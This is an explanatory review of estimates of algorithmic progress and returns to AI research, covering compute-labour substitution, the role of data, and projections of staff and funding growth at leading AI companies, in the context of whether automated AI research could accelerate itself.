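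In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running models instead of training them. They used the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download, to track the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of better hardware, about 1.3x a year, they found that efficiency grew 3.2x a year. Other researchers have found that prices for a given level of performance fell 9x to 900x a year, but those declines also reflect cheaper chips, changes in pricing, and developers spending more on training to make models cheaper to run.

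Estimates of 10x or more a year rely mainly on picking a level of performance, finding models that reached it, and measuring how quickly the training compute they needed fell. Scher (2025) got a median of 16x a year this way, according to Ho's essay, and settled on 20x as an overall guess. Usually only a few models are close to any given level, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a gain of about 240 million times in a year.

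Estimates also vary by method when the same researchers make them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at 6x, 10x or 20x a year, depending on the approach.

Ho's best guess in February 2026 was 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2x and 50x. Ho says the guess might change from day to day. It is higher than the older figures partly because it is meant to cover all of post-training, for which companies publish too little data to fit a trend.

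| Estimate | What became more efficient | Growth factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining of language models | 2.7x, often rounded to 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running open-weight models | 3.2x | 1.5x to 6.8x (90%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3.6x | 2x to 37x (95%) |
| Ho and other colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 2x to 50x (95%) |
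| Scher | Mostly pretraining | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) |
| Ho (2026) | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

The range for the first estimate is wider than in the original paper because Ho recalculated it with newer data.

Progress cannot have run at 10x a year since 2019 at every level of performance. Over seven years, that rate would produce a 10-million-fold gain, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 700-fold gain at GPT-2's level. Either progress has sped up or the gains are much larger for more capable models. In another of Ho's comparisons, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the same amount of training compute. That implies progress of 2x to 5x a year.

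Benchmarks can also overstate progress if developers train their models to do well on them, though Ho thinks this effect is modest. A more serious objection is that the statistical model in one of Ho's papers assumes all companies had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine, but could also raise it.

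### Returns at different growth rates

The table shows r for progress of 3x and 10x a year, using four of the growth rates for effort from the earlier sections.

| Growth in effort per year | r if efficiency grows 3x | r if efficiency grows 10x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.23x (research staff across the field) | 5.3 | 11.1 |
| 2x (staff at leading companies) | 1.58 | 3.3 |
| 2.3x (OpenAI's staff since ChatGPT) | 1.32 | 2.8 |
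| 3x (staff and compute together) | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The choice of effort measure changes r more than fivefold, while raising the rate of progress from 3x to 10x only about doubles it. This is because 10x growth is 2.1 times as fast as 3x growth in log points. Ho overstates the effect in writing that the higher rate of progress should raise estimates of r "several-fold".

Ho's full range makes a larger difference to r. If effort grows 2.3x a year, r is 0.83 with progress of 2x a year and 4.7 with progress of 50x a year.

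Cunningham and colleagues use an r of exactly 1, the value in the bottom row for 3x progress. Both inputs are rounded, and the table shows that a lower figure for effort or a higher one for progress would raise r.

### What r would mean if AI did all the research

Researchers care whether r is above 1 because this could determine whether progress speeds up after AI takes over AI research. Suppose AI systems do all the work on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles research effort. The next doubling of efficiency takes more work, because ideas have become harder to find, but there are also more researchers to do it. Progress speeds up if the number of researchers grows faster than the work each doubling requires, which happens when r is above 1.

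Eth and Davidson illustrate this in their paper for Forethought by imagining one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. They assume that the first two papers double efficiency, and that each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version of the example and 1.5 times as many in the other.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if the number triples | Time taken | Papers needed if the number rises by half | Time taken |
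|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

In the first version, r is about 0.63, and progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. The second has an r of about 1.7, and its doublings speed up so much that infinitely many would take eight months in total. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall eventually as efficiency approaches physical limits, which would keep progress finite, but they think these limits could be far away.

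Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. If the first doubling of efficiency took a month and r was 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, and efficiency would rise about 30-fold in the first year. If r were 3 instead, each doubling would take 37% less time than the last, and the fifth would take less than five days.

These examples assume that research needs only labour. If experiments also need chips, and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AI workforce less than doubles research effort. Ho and Whitfill give labour a weight of one third, which reduces an r of 1.89 to an effective value of 0.63. This adjustment brings all of their estimates below 1. Eth and Davidson make a smaller correction for fixed hardware because, they argue, more efficient methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. Their correction lowers a range of 1–4 to about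 0.5–2.

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so today's threshold for self-sustaining acceleration also depends on how much gains in AI capabilities raise research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure those capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points for each log point of algorithmic efficiency. If r is 1, each extra index point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration, because 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1.

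To estimate the actual effect, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's researchers went from no benefit to the fourfold gain they reported in the company's poll, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9%. This is below the threshold, even though the poll probably overstated the gain.

That conclusion depends on the rate of progress. If efficiency grew 10x a year instead of 3x, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the 9% that a point was worth would exceed it. But the fourfold gain applies only to researchers, who are one part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one third, a point was worth only about 3%, which is below the threshold at either rate of progress.

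### The published estimates

Computer chess has some of the best data for estimating r, because the ratings of chess programs show how much they improved from year to year. Most other fields have only an average rate of progress over a decade. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) puts r for chess programs at 0.83, and Tadepalli converted the estimate's standard error of 0.15 into a range of 0.53 to 1.12. But chess programs are not much like language models. The same kind of analysis gave an r of 1.1 for linear programming, a common optimisation method, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

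For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4, which measures effort by the number of researchers in the field. Tadepalli reports that *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives 1.2 for the same field. The two estimates are close, but they may rest on the same measurement of progress, since few exist for image recognition.

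Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), estimated r for language models in two ways. They first measured effort by the number of papers on both language processing and deep learning, which gave an r of 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. The same method gave 1.26 for image recognition. They then measured effort by OpenAI's staff and compute. They put the growth of this effort at 1.15 log points a year and progress at 1.1, which gives an r of 0.96.

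The first result is about twice the second, mostly because the two use different measures of effort. Neither measure is good. The paper count leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique from image recognition that language models use. The measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out everyone else's research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including universities would raise r, since university staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's.

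| Estimate | Area | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Epoch AI | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, from papers | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, from papers | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, from OpenAI's inputs | Language models | 0.96 | |
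| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1.0 | |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software in general | | 1 to 4 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Eth and Davidson's range is partly a judgement. They start from estimates like those for image recognition and raise them because most of the measurements leave out post-training and new capabilities. They think accounting for each of these could double r, but they don't measure either effect.

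They also calculate an r of about 4 for algorithms in general, their weakest figure. The median type of algorithm in their source improved by 28% a year on large problems. They divide this by 7%, the approximate annual growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees between 1970 and 2014. Using log points would lower the result to 3.6. The bigger problem is that few American programmers work on improving algorithms, and much of the research took place in other countries.

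The median also depends heavily on which algorithm types were sampled. Close to half of them hardly improved, and about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years. The median gain of 28% a year is near the slow end of that second group. If the sample had included a few more types that never improved, the median could have been close to zero, and so could r.

Tadepalli divides 0.92 log points of progress by 0.86 of staff growth to get an r of 1.07, which means that a doubling of cumulative effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Half the weight in the progress figure goes to the running costs that Gundlach and colleagues measured, because these determine how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. The other half is split equally between the 2.7x figure for pretraining, a similar figure for image recognition, and a figure of only about 1.1x a year that excludes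 gains that depend on the scale of training.

To test how much the uncertain inputs matter, Tadepalli drew random values for them 200,000 times. In 49% of the draws, AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. Tadepalli cautions that this share is not the probability that such acceleration will happen. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while the exact growth of effort would remove only 11%.

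The choice of effort measure seems to matter less here than in the earlier table because Tadepalli lets progress vary from 1.5x to 7.5x a year but effort only from 1.9x to 3.2x. In log points, the highest rate of progress is 4.8 times the lowest, while the ratio for effort is only 1.8. If the range for effort extended down to the 1.23x figure for the whole field, its ratio would be 5.6. The 11% therefore reflects how little the growth estimates for leading companies differ, and doesn't address the larger question of whether those companies are the right group to count.

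### When the growth rates don't match

Calculating r properly requires knowing how fast the effort that produced the measured progress grew. None of the calculations for language models uses a good estimate of that growth.

One company's staff count is the wrong comparison for gains that many organisations produced. The mismatch is clearest for running costs. Gundlach and colleagues measured open-weight models, but the staff counts come from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main models are not open. A developer of open models may well have learned from OpenAI's work, but OpenAI's hiring is a poor measure of that developer's effort.

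Using the whole field's growth instead can overestimate r. Dividing Tadepalli's progress figure by the field's 1.23x growth gives an r of 4.4, which is far too high if outside researchers contributed little to the measured progress. In the earlier example where companies could use 10% of outside work, effort grew 1.6x a year, which would give an r of about 2.

The progress and staff figures also often cover different years. The 3x figure for progress covers 2012 to 2023, while most of the staff figures begin in late 2022 or 2023, so the two periods overlap by about a year. The table shows how much the choice of years matters, using the unrounded 2.7x for pretraining.

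| Measure of progress | Measure of effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 (2.7x) | OpenAI's staff since late 2022 (2.3x) | 1.2 |
| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 (2.7x) | OpenAI's staff, 2016 to early 2023 (1.4x) | 2.9 |
| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 (2.7x) | AI patents since 2012 (1.3x) | 3.8 |
| Running costs, 2024 to 2025 (3.2x) | Staff at leading companies since late 2022 (2.4x) | 1.3 |
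| Ho's best guess for all training (10x) | OpenAI's staff since late 2022 (2.3x) | 2.8 |

The first row has the lowest r and the worst mismatch between the years covered by its progress and staff growth figures. OpenAI hired much faster after ChatGPT than before, so dividing the older progress by the newer staff growth makes research look less productive than it was. The second and third rows fix this mismatch, but OpenAI was a small part of the field before 2023, and patents don't measure the number of researchers. All five rows leave out compute, and including it would lower r if compute grew faster than staff.

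The change in hiring after ChatGPT offers a rough test of the equation. If OpenAI's staff is a fair measure of effort and λ is 1, the years before ChatGPT give an r of 2.9. When staff growth rose to 2.3x a year, progress should have sped up gradually. In the equation, efficiency depends on all the research done so far, and that total grows more slowly than the staff at first because it includes years of work by a smaller group. With an r of 2.9, progress should have risen from 2.7x a year in late 2022 to about 9x in late 2025, and should eventually reach 12x.

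Ho's best guess of 10x fits this prediction, though it includes post-training gains that the older figure leaves out. The 3.2x figure for running costs does not fit. If it is closer to the true rate of progress, either the returns to research have fallen since 2022 or OpenAI's hiring is a poor measure of the effort behind open-weight models. Better data on training compute would help decide between these explanations, but companies have published little for models released since 2024.

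## Whether effort, compute or data drives the progress

Estimates of r attribute all of the growth in algorithmic efficiency to research effort. But as the leading companies hired researchers, they also bought more compute for experiments, trained larger models and paid for better data. Any of these could have produced part of the growth, and because they all increased together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

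Longer records of the same trends wouldn't show which input drives progress. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's research staff doubles every year, its compute quadruples and its algorithmic efficiency triples. These trends fit perfectly if each doubling of staff produces 1.58 doublings of efficiency and compute has no effect. They fit just as well if each doubling of compute produces 0.79 doublings of efficiency and staff have no effect, or if both contribute part of the gain. Telling these explanations apart requires a case where one input changed and the others didn't.

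Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this problem probably makes estimates of r too high. Some of the gains that people attribute to better software may have depended on rising compute, so r would be lower at a company whose compute stopped growing.

### Can researchers and compute replace each other?

One way to separate the effects of labour and compute is to look at prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so a company that can easily use chips in place of people should have bought many more chips per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this idea to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.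 If wages double relative to that price, a company will use four times as much compute per researcher if σ is 2, twice as much if σ is 1, and the same amount if σ is 0.

The same number determines how much a company gains from adding researchers without adding chips. Whitfill and Wu combine the two inputs in a standard formula:

R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). As a company adds labour to a fixed number of chips, research effort can grow without limit if σ is 1 or higher, but approaches a ceiling if σ is below 1.

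The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25. The headcounts come from PitchBook and include all staff. They took wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where they could, and otherwise estimated them from sources such as job advertisements and websites where employees report their pay. They priced compute at the hourly rent of the chips each company was probably using.

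Research compute was the hardest to measure. They added up the estimated training compute of each company's models and assumed that research compute was always a third as large, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Josh You's estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute that year suggests a very different ratio. The error wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

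Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to these data. In the compute model, research depends on labour and total research compute. The estimated σ is 2.58, which means the two inputs replace each other easily. In the frontier-experiments model, research depends on labour and the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. They calculated that number by dividing research compute by training compute and multiplying by a constant that reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. This model gives a σ of −0.10, which makes no sense in theory but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing unless the company can also run more frontier-scale experiments.

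The results differ because the price of compute falls in one model and rises in the other. The first uses the price of computation itself, which fell relative to wages. Companies shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if it could replace people. The second uses the price of an experiment at a fixed fraction of frontier scale, which rose because training runs grew faster than computation became cheaper. For example, if the price of computation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, such an experiment costs five times as much. Companies still spent a rising share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that their researchers couldn't do without them.

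| Data used | σ in the compute model | σ in the frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but changing how they calculate compute prices lowers the compute model's σ to 0.89. That is too close to the threshold of 1 to tell which side the true value is on. The high estimates may also reflect companies learning that larger models work better, which would have led them to buy more compute even if it had not become cheaper.

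The frontier-experiments model has a more basic flaw. Because research compute is always a third of training compute in these data, the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Assuming a fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so a close fit is expected, and the model explains 98% of the variation. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

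### Smaller, cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Whitfill and Wu's study responded to Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), which argued that a shortage of compute would limit AI research less than a shortage of equipment limits other industries. The table shows how much faster progress could become under the standard formula with unlimited labour and today's chips, if labour and compute start with equal weight.

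| σ | Maximum speed of progress relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2x |
| 0.67 | 4x |
| 0.71 (an estimate for US manufacturing) | 6x |
| 0.83 | 32x |
| 0.91 | 1,024x |
| 1 | No limit |

Davidson finds a maximum below 10x implausible and thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Davidson bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and describes the essay containing it as "thrown together quickly".

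Davidson and Eth argue that better methods let researchers run experiments with less compute. This reduction disappears in the frontier-experiments model, because the company uses the better methods to train a more capable model and its experiments have to keep up. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but they may learn little from such runs about what works at ever larger scales.

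Davidson also argues that frontier-scale experiments can't be essential, because progress hasn't slowed even though the world can run fewer of them than it could ten years ago. The number has fallen because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. This argument would be strong evidence against a σ near zero if the number had also fallen at the companies responsible for most of the progress. A reader objected that a company could have kept its number constant by raising its research budget in line with the size of its training runs. Davidson thought, but was not confident, that the largest runs took up a much smaller share of OpenAI's compute in 2015 than they do now, which would mean that OpenAI can run fewer of them today.

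In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, but the labour in frontier research by only three or four. He argued that if neither could replace the other, more compute should by now be almost worthless, yet companies still pay a lot for both. Another reader replied that prices also matter, because companies would buy more compute per researcher as it became cheaper even if the two were poor substitutes. Davidson found Greenblatt's argument compelling against the simple version of the compute bottleneck, but weaker if the scarce input is frontier-scale experiments, because their number has changed much less.

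Researchers can also save compute by choosing their experiments better. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes a small test of this with an AI agent that uses part of its inference budget to plan which research direction to try next. On six tasks, its results were comparable to or better than another agent's, with 29% fewer research attempts (112 instead of 158). If a company could cut the compute for its experiments by the same proportion, the effect would be like having 1.4 times as many chips for them. Training runs growing 5x a year would outgrow that advantage in less than three months, so researchers would have to keep getting better at choosing experiments.

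### Methods that gain from scale

A company's measured algorithmic progress could depend on training compute even if the company needed no compute for experiments, because some methods save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) while looking for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

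The researchers started with a small modern language model, replaced its components one at a time with older equivalents, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most components gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the individual gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Adding published estimates for things they didn't test, such as better training data, brought the total to 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

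Most of the remaining gain seems to come from replacing the LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They then extended these trends to the training compute typical of notable models in 2023.

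| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain in log points |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Correcting the ratio of training data to model size | 3.7x | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total gain, and their benefit depends on scale. At the small scale of 10^16 operations, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold.

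A company could therefore appear to make rapid algorithmic progress without discovering anything. If it used the same modern design every year and increased only its training compute, in line with the historical trend, its efficiency would rise about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but wouldn't change relative to an ordinary Transformer.

This could substantially change estimates of r. Growth of 63% a year is 0.49 log points, and the commonly used figure of 3x for algorithmic progress is 1.10. If the 3x included the whole effect, research would account for the remaining 0.61. With effort growing 3x a year, r would then be 0.55 instead of 1. But this calculation ignores later research's role in making larger training runs possible, and it attributes the Transformer's growing benefit to scale, although researchers had to invent the Transformer.

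The evidence for such a large effect depends on a long extrapolation. The Transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the LSTMs at most 20.5 million. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, while the 2023 figure is 1.3 × 10^22, more than 100,000 times as many. Over that range, a small error in the slope of a trend leads to a large error in the estimate. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction. They also warn that LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs.

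Scale is also a poor explanation for the most recent progress. Ho notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### How much comes from better data

The case for data is that models with very similar designs can perform very differently. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's older Llama 2. Their architectures and training set-ups are practically identical, but Qwen3 is far better, and Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to training data. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, whereas Qwen3 also learned from huge numbers of artificial mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests people use to compare models.

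AI companies behave as if data matters. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from large AI developers. Millidge also guessed that spending on data was growing 3–4x a year, but had too little information to be sure.

Some of the apparent gains from data come from not counting all the compute used. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with only 3% of the teacher's training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's training compute, which makes this look like a gain of more than 30-fold, even though DistilBERT couldn't have existed without the teacher.

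Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the data explanation by retraining models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model design and one public dataset. They trained models with different combinations of design and dataset, using up to 10^19 operations per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 design with the 2025 one reduced it 3.7-fold. By this measure, data accounted for about two thirds of the gain on a log scale.

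Multiplying the two gains gives 44-fold, but using the newest data and the newest design together gave only about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57x a year. The two gains therefore overlap considerably, as the separate improvements to the Transformer did. The combined rate is also about half the usual estimate of 3x a year for pretraining, perhaps because the experiment was too small to capture gains that depend on scale.

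These results may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would force the developer to repeat the same material many times. Their measure also misses much of the benefit of better designs, which was to keep large training runs from failing or running out of memory.

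The two retraining studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Patel and Han's oldest design, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to the Transformer, which produced most of Gundlach and colleagues' gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text rather than how well they answer questions, and did no experiments on data. After some readers took their paper as support for Millidge's view, a co-author replied that they had never claimed that data explained the remaining gap. Together, the studies suggest that the Transformer was the largest source of gains over the whole period since 2012, and that data has mattered more since 2019, at least in small models.

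A rougher estimate comes from nanochat, an open project that trained a model to match GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from making better use of the hardware and 8x from data. Leaving out cheaper hardware, data would account for 45% of the gain in log points. These numbers are guesses that multiply to the right total, so they show that this breakdown is possible but do little to confirm it.

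Even if data drives most of the progress, research effort may still be the cause. The newest dataset in Patel and Han's experiment, UltraFineWeb, relies on a filter that predicts which text will make a model perform better. Researchers have to build such a filter and train many models to find out whether it works. Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could run many of these tests too. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow an AI-driven acceleration of research but not stop it.

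Paying doctors or programmers to write examples is different, because the benefit depends on how many examples a company buys as well as how good its ideas are. Counting these purchases would hardly change the growth rate of effort, though. If data made up 10% of research spending and grew 3.5x a year, adding it to Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI would raise growth in effort from 1.15 to 1.16 log points. The purchases would matter more in explaining what produces the gains, since a company could improve its models by buying more data even if it hired no researchers.

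### Experiments that could separate the causes

Ho and Whitfill proposed experiments because they thought existing records could add little more. One was to vary training data and algorithms separately, which Patel and Han have since done at small scale. Repeating that test with much larger models would show whether the benefit of better data shrinks with scale, as Patel and Han suspect, and whether newer designs become more valuable.

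Another proposal was to assign compute budgets to research teams at random. Suppose some teams received half the usual compute, with the same number of people. If they made 63% as much progress as the others, a 1% increase in compute would raise progress by about 0.67%, which is the value Ho and Whitfill inferred from OpenAI's spending. If they made 95% as much progress, the figure would be only 0.07%, and staff growth would matter far more than the spending shares imply. If they made half as much progress, progress would be proportional to compute.

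Varying the number of researchers as well would help to estimate σ. If σ is near zero, extra researchers would help only teams with spare compute, whereas if it is well above 1, they would help even the teams with the smallest budgets. A short trial could still make compute look more essential than it is, because teams need time to find ways of working with less. Davidson notes that studies of other industries also tend to find more substitution between labour and equipment over longer periods. Teams would also have to keep their discoveries from one another during the trial, or those with small budgets could benefit from other teams' experiments.

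Whitfill and Wu planned to run randomised trials of their own, but Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies for one in September 2026. They suggested using AI agents instead of human researchers to make the trial cheaper. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment that could be used for this. An AI agent receives a fixed budget and decides how much to spend on generating data, training models and evaluating them. The experimenter can change only the budget to see how the agent's results depend on it, but would also have to vary the number or ability of the agents to separate the effects of labour and compute. The results might not apply to human researchers, who may be better at judging which experiments to skip.

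Ho and Whitfill also wanted to know how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If small runs reliably identified the best methods, researchers could replace large experiments with small ones, and Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model would be wrong. If the ranking of methods often changed with scale, companies would need more experiment compute as their models grew. The leading companies already test promising methods at several scales before using them in a major training run, so they could provide much of the evidence by publishing their past results, including those for methods that failed.

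## Projections of how long effort can keep doubling

If OpenAI's staff kept doubling every year, the company would have about 210,000 employees in July 2030 and 1.8 million in July 2033. Heninger calculated these numbers from the 2025 trends and called the extrapolation reckless. Growth at that pace will probably end well before 2033, because the leading companies would run short of researchers and of investors' money. Algorithmic progress would then slow over several years, unless AI systems did enough of the research to make up for the slower growth in staff.

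### Extrapolated and actual headcounts

Heninger extended each company's trend, using market-research counts and then Epoch AI's counts.

| Trend | July 2027 | July 2030 | July 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, market-research counts (2.0x a year) | 26,000 | 210,000 | 1.8 million |
| OpenAI, Epoch AI's counts (1.7x) | 7,400 | 37,000 | 180,000 |
| Anthropic, market-research counts (2.4x) | 11,000 | 160,000 | 2.4 million |
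| Anthropic, Epoch AI's counts (3x) | 14,000 | 360,000 | 9.4 million |
| Google DeepMind (1.4x) | 11,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 |

Most of these headcounts are no larger than those of today's biggest employers. Microsoft has 228,000 employees and Walmart 2.1 million, so Heninger saw no hard limit on hiring before 2033. But the trends must end at some point, since continuing the one in the first row would give OpenAI 32 billion employees by 2047.

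OpenAI already has far fewer employees than that row projects. Tetley (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in March 2026 that the company had about 4,500 employees and wanted about 8,000 by the end of the year. The market-research trend implies 10,700 in March and 18,000 in December, while the trend in Epoch AI's counts implies 3,800 and 5,700. OpenAI could reach its target by continuing to grow at about 2.1x a year, its rate since November 2023. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, within 14% of the number each of its trends implies.

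An error in the starting headcount matters less than an error in the growth rate. If OpenAI had half as many employees as Heninger thought but still doubled its staff every year, it would reach any given size one year later. If its staff grew 1.7x a year instead of 2x, it would have less than a third as many employees in 2033 as it would with yearly doubling.

### Researchers, pay and money

AI researchers are scarcer than salespeople, whom companies can hire from any industry. In the earlier example, the leading companies employed 5,000 (an invented figure) of the world's 50,000 AI researchers. If they double that number every year while the world total grows 1.23x, they will employ every AI researcher in the world in less than five years. Retraining physicists and software engineers would postpone this limit, but eventually the companies' research staff can grow only as fast as the world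 total.

Scarcity also makes researchers expensive. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 employees, mostly on salaries and share awards. At the same cost per employee, 210,000 employees would cost about £490 billion a year. OpenAI as a whole spent $34 billion in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). A small office may have an unusually high share of senior researchers, and a rising share price makes share awards look more expensive, so the average cost would surely fall in a much larger company, but it would have to fall a very long way for a company with OpenAI's 2025 spending to employ 210,000 people.

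Heninger's investment trends can't continue for as long as the staff trends. By September 2025, OpenAI had received about $62 billion from investors, and its total was growing 2.2x a year. Anthropic had received about $30 billion, growing 3.5x a year. If these trends continued, the two companies and xAI would together have received $23 trillion by July 2030, more than a third of the value of the US stock market. By 2033, the total would exceed all the wealth in the world.

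So far, investors have put in more than the trends predicted. *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI secured $110 billion of new investment in February 2026. With the earlier $62 billion, that makes $172 billion, a total the trend would have reached only in November. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, compared with about $115 billion on its trend. But Anthropic still had $131 billion of that in hand. Heninger assumed that companies spend most of what they raise, which Anthropic hasn't done, so its fundraising is a poor guide to how fast its spending has grown.

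Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic would take 20 years to spend that much at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, but only about two and a half years if its spending kept growing 4.2x a year, as it has since 2023. Local opposition may also limit how fast companies can build data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects that developers cancelled for this reason in the first quarter of 2026.

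### OpenAI's forecast of its research spending

OpenAI expected slower growth. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company projected its spending on research compute to rise most steeply in 2026 and start levelling off by about 2028. The same projection left around $40 billion for other research costs in 2030, apparently mostly staff pay. That would cover 80,000 people at $500,000 each, or about 13,000 at $3 million each.

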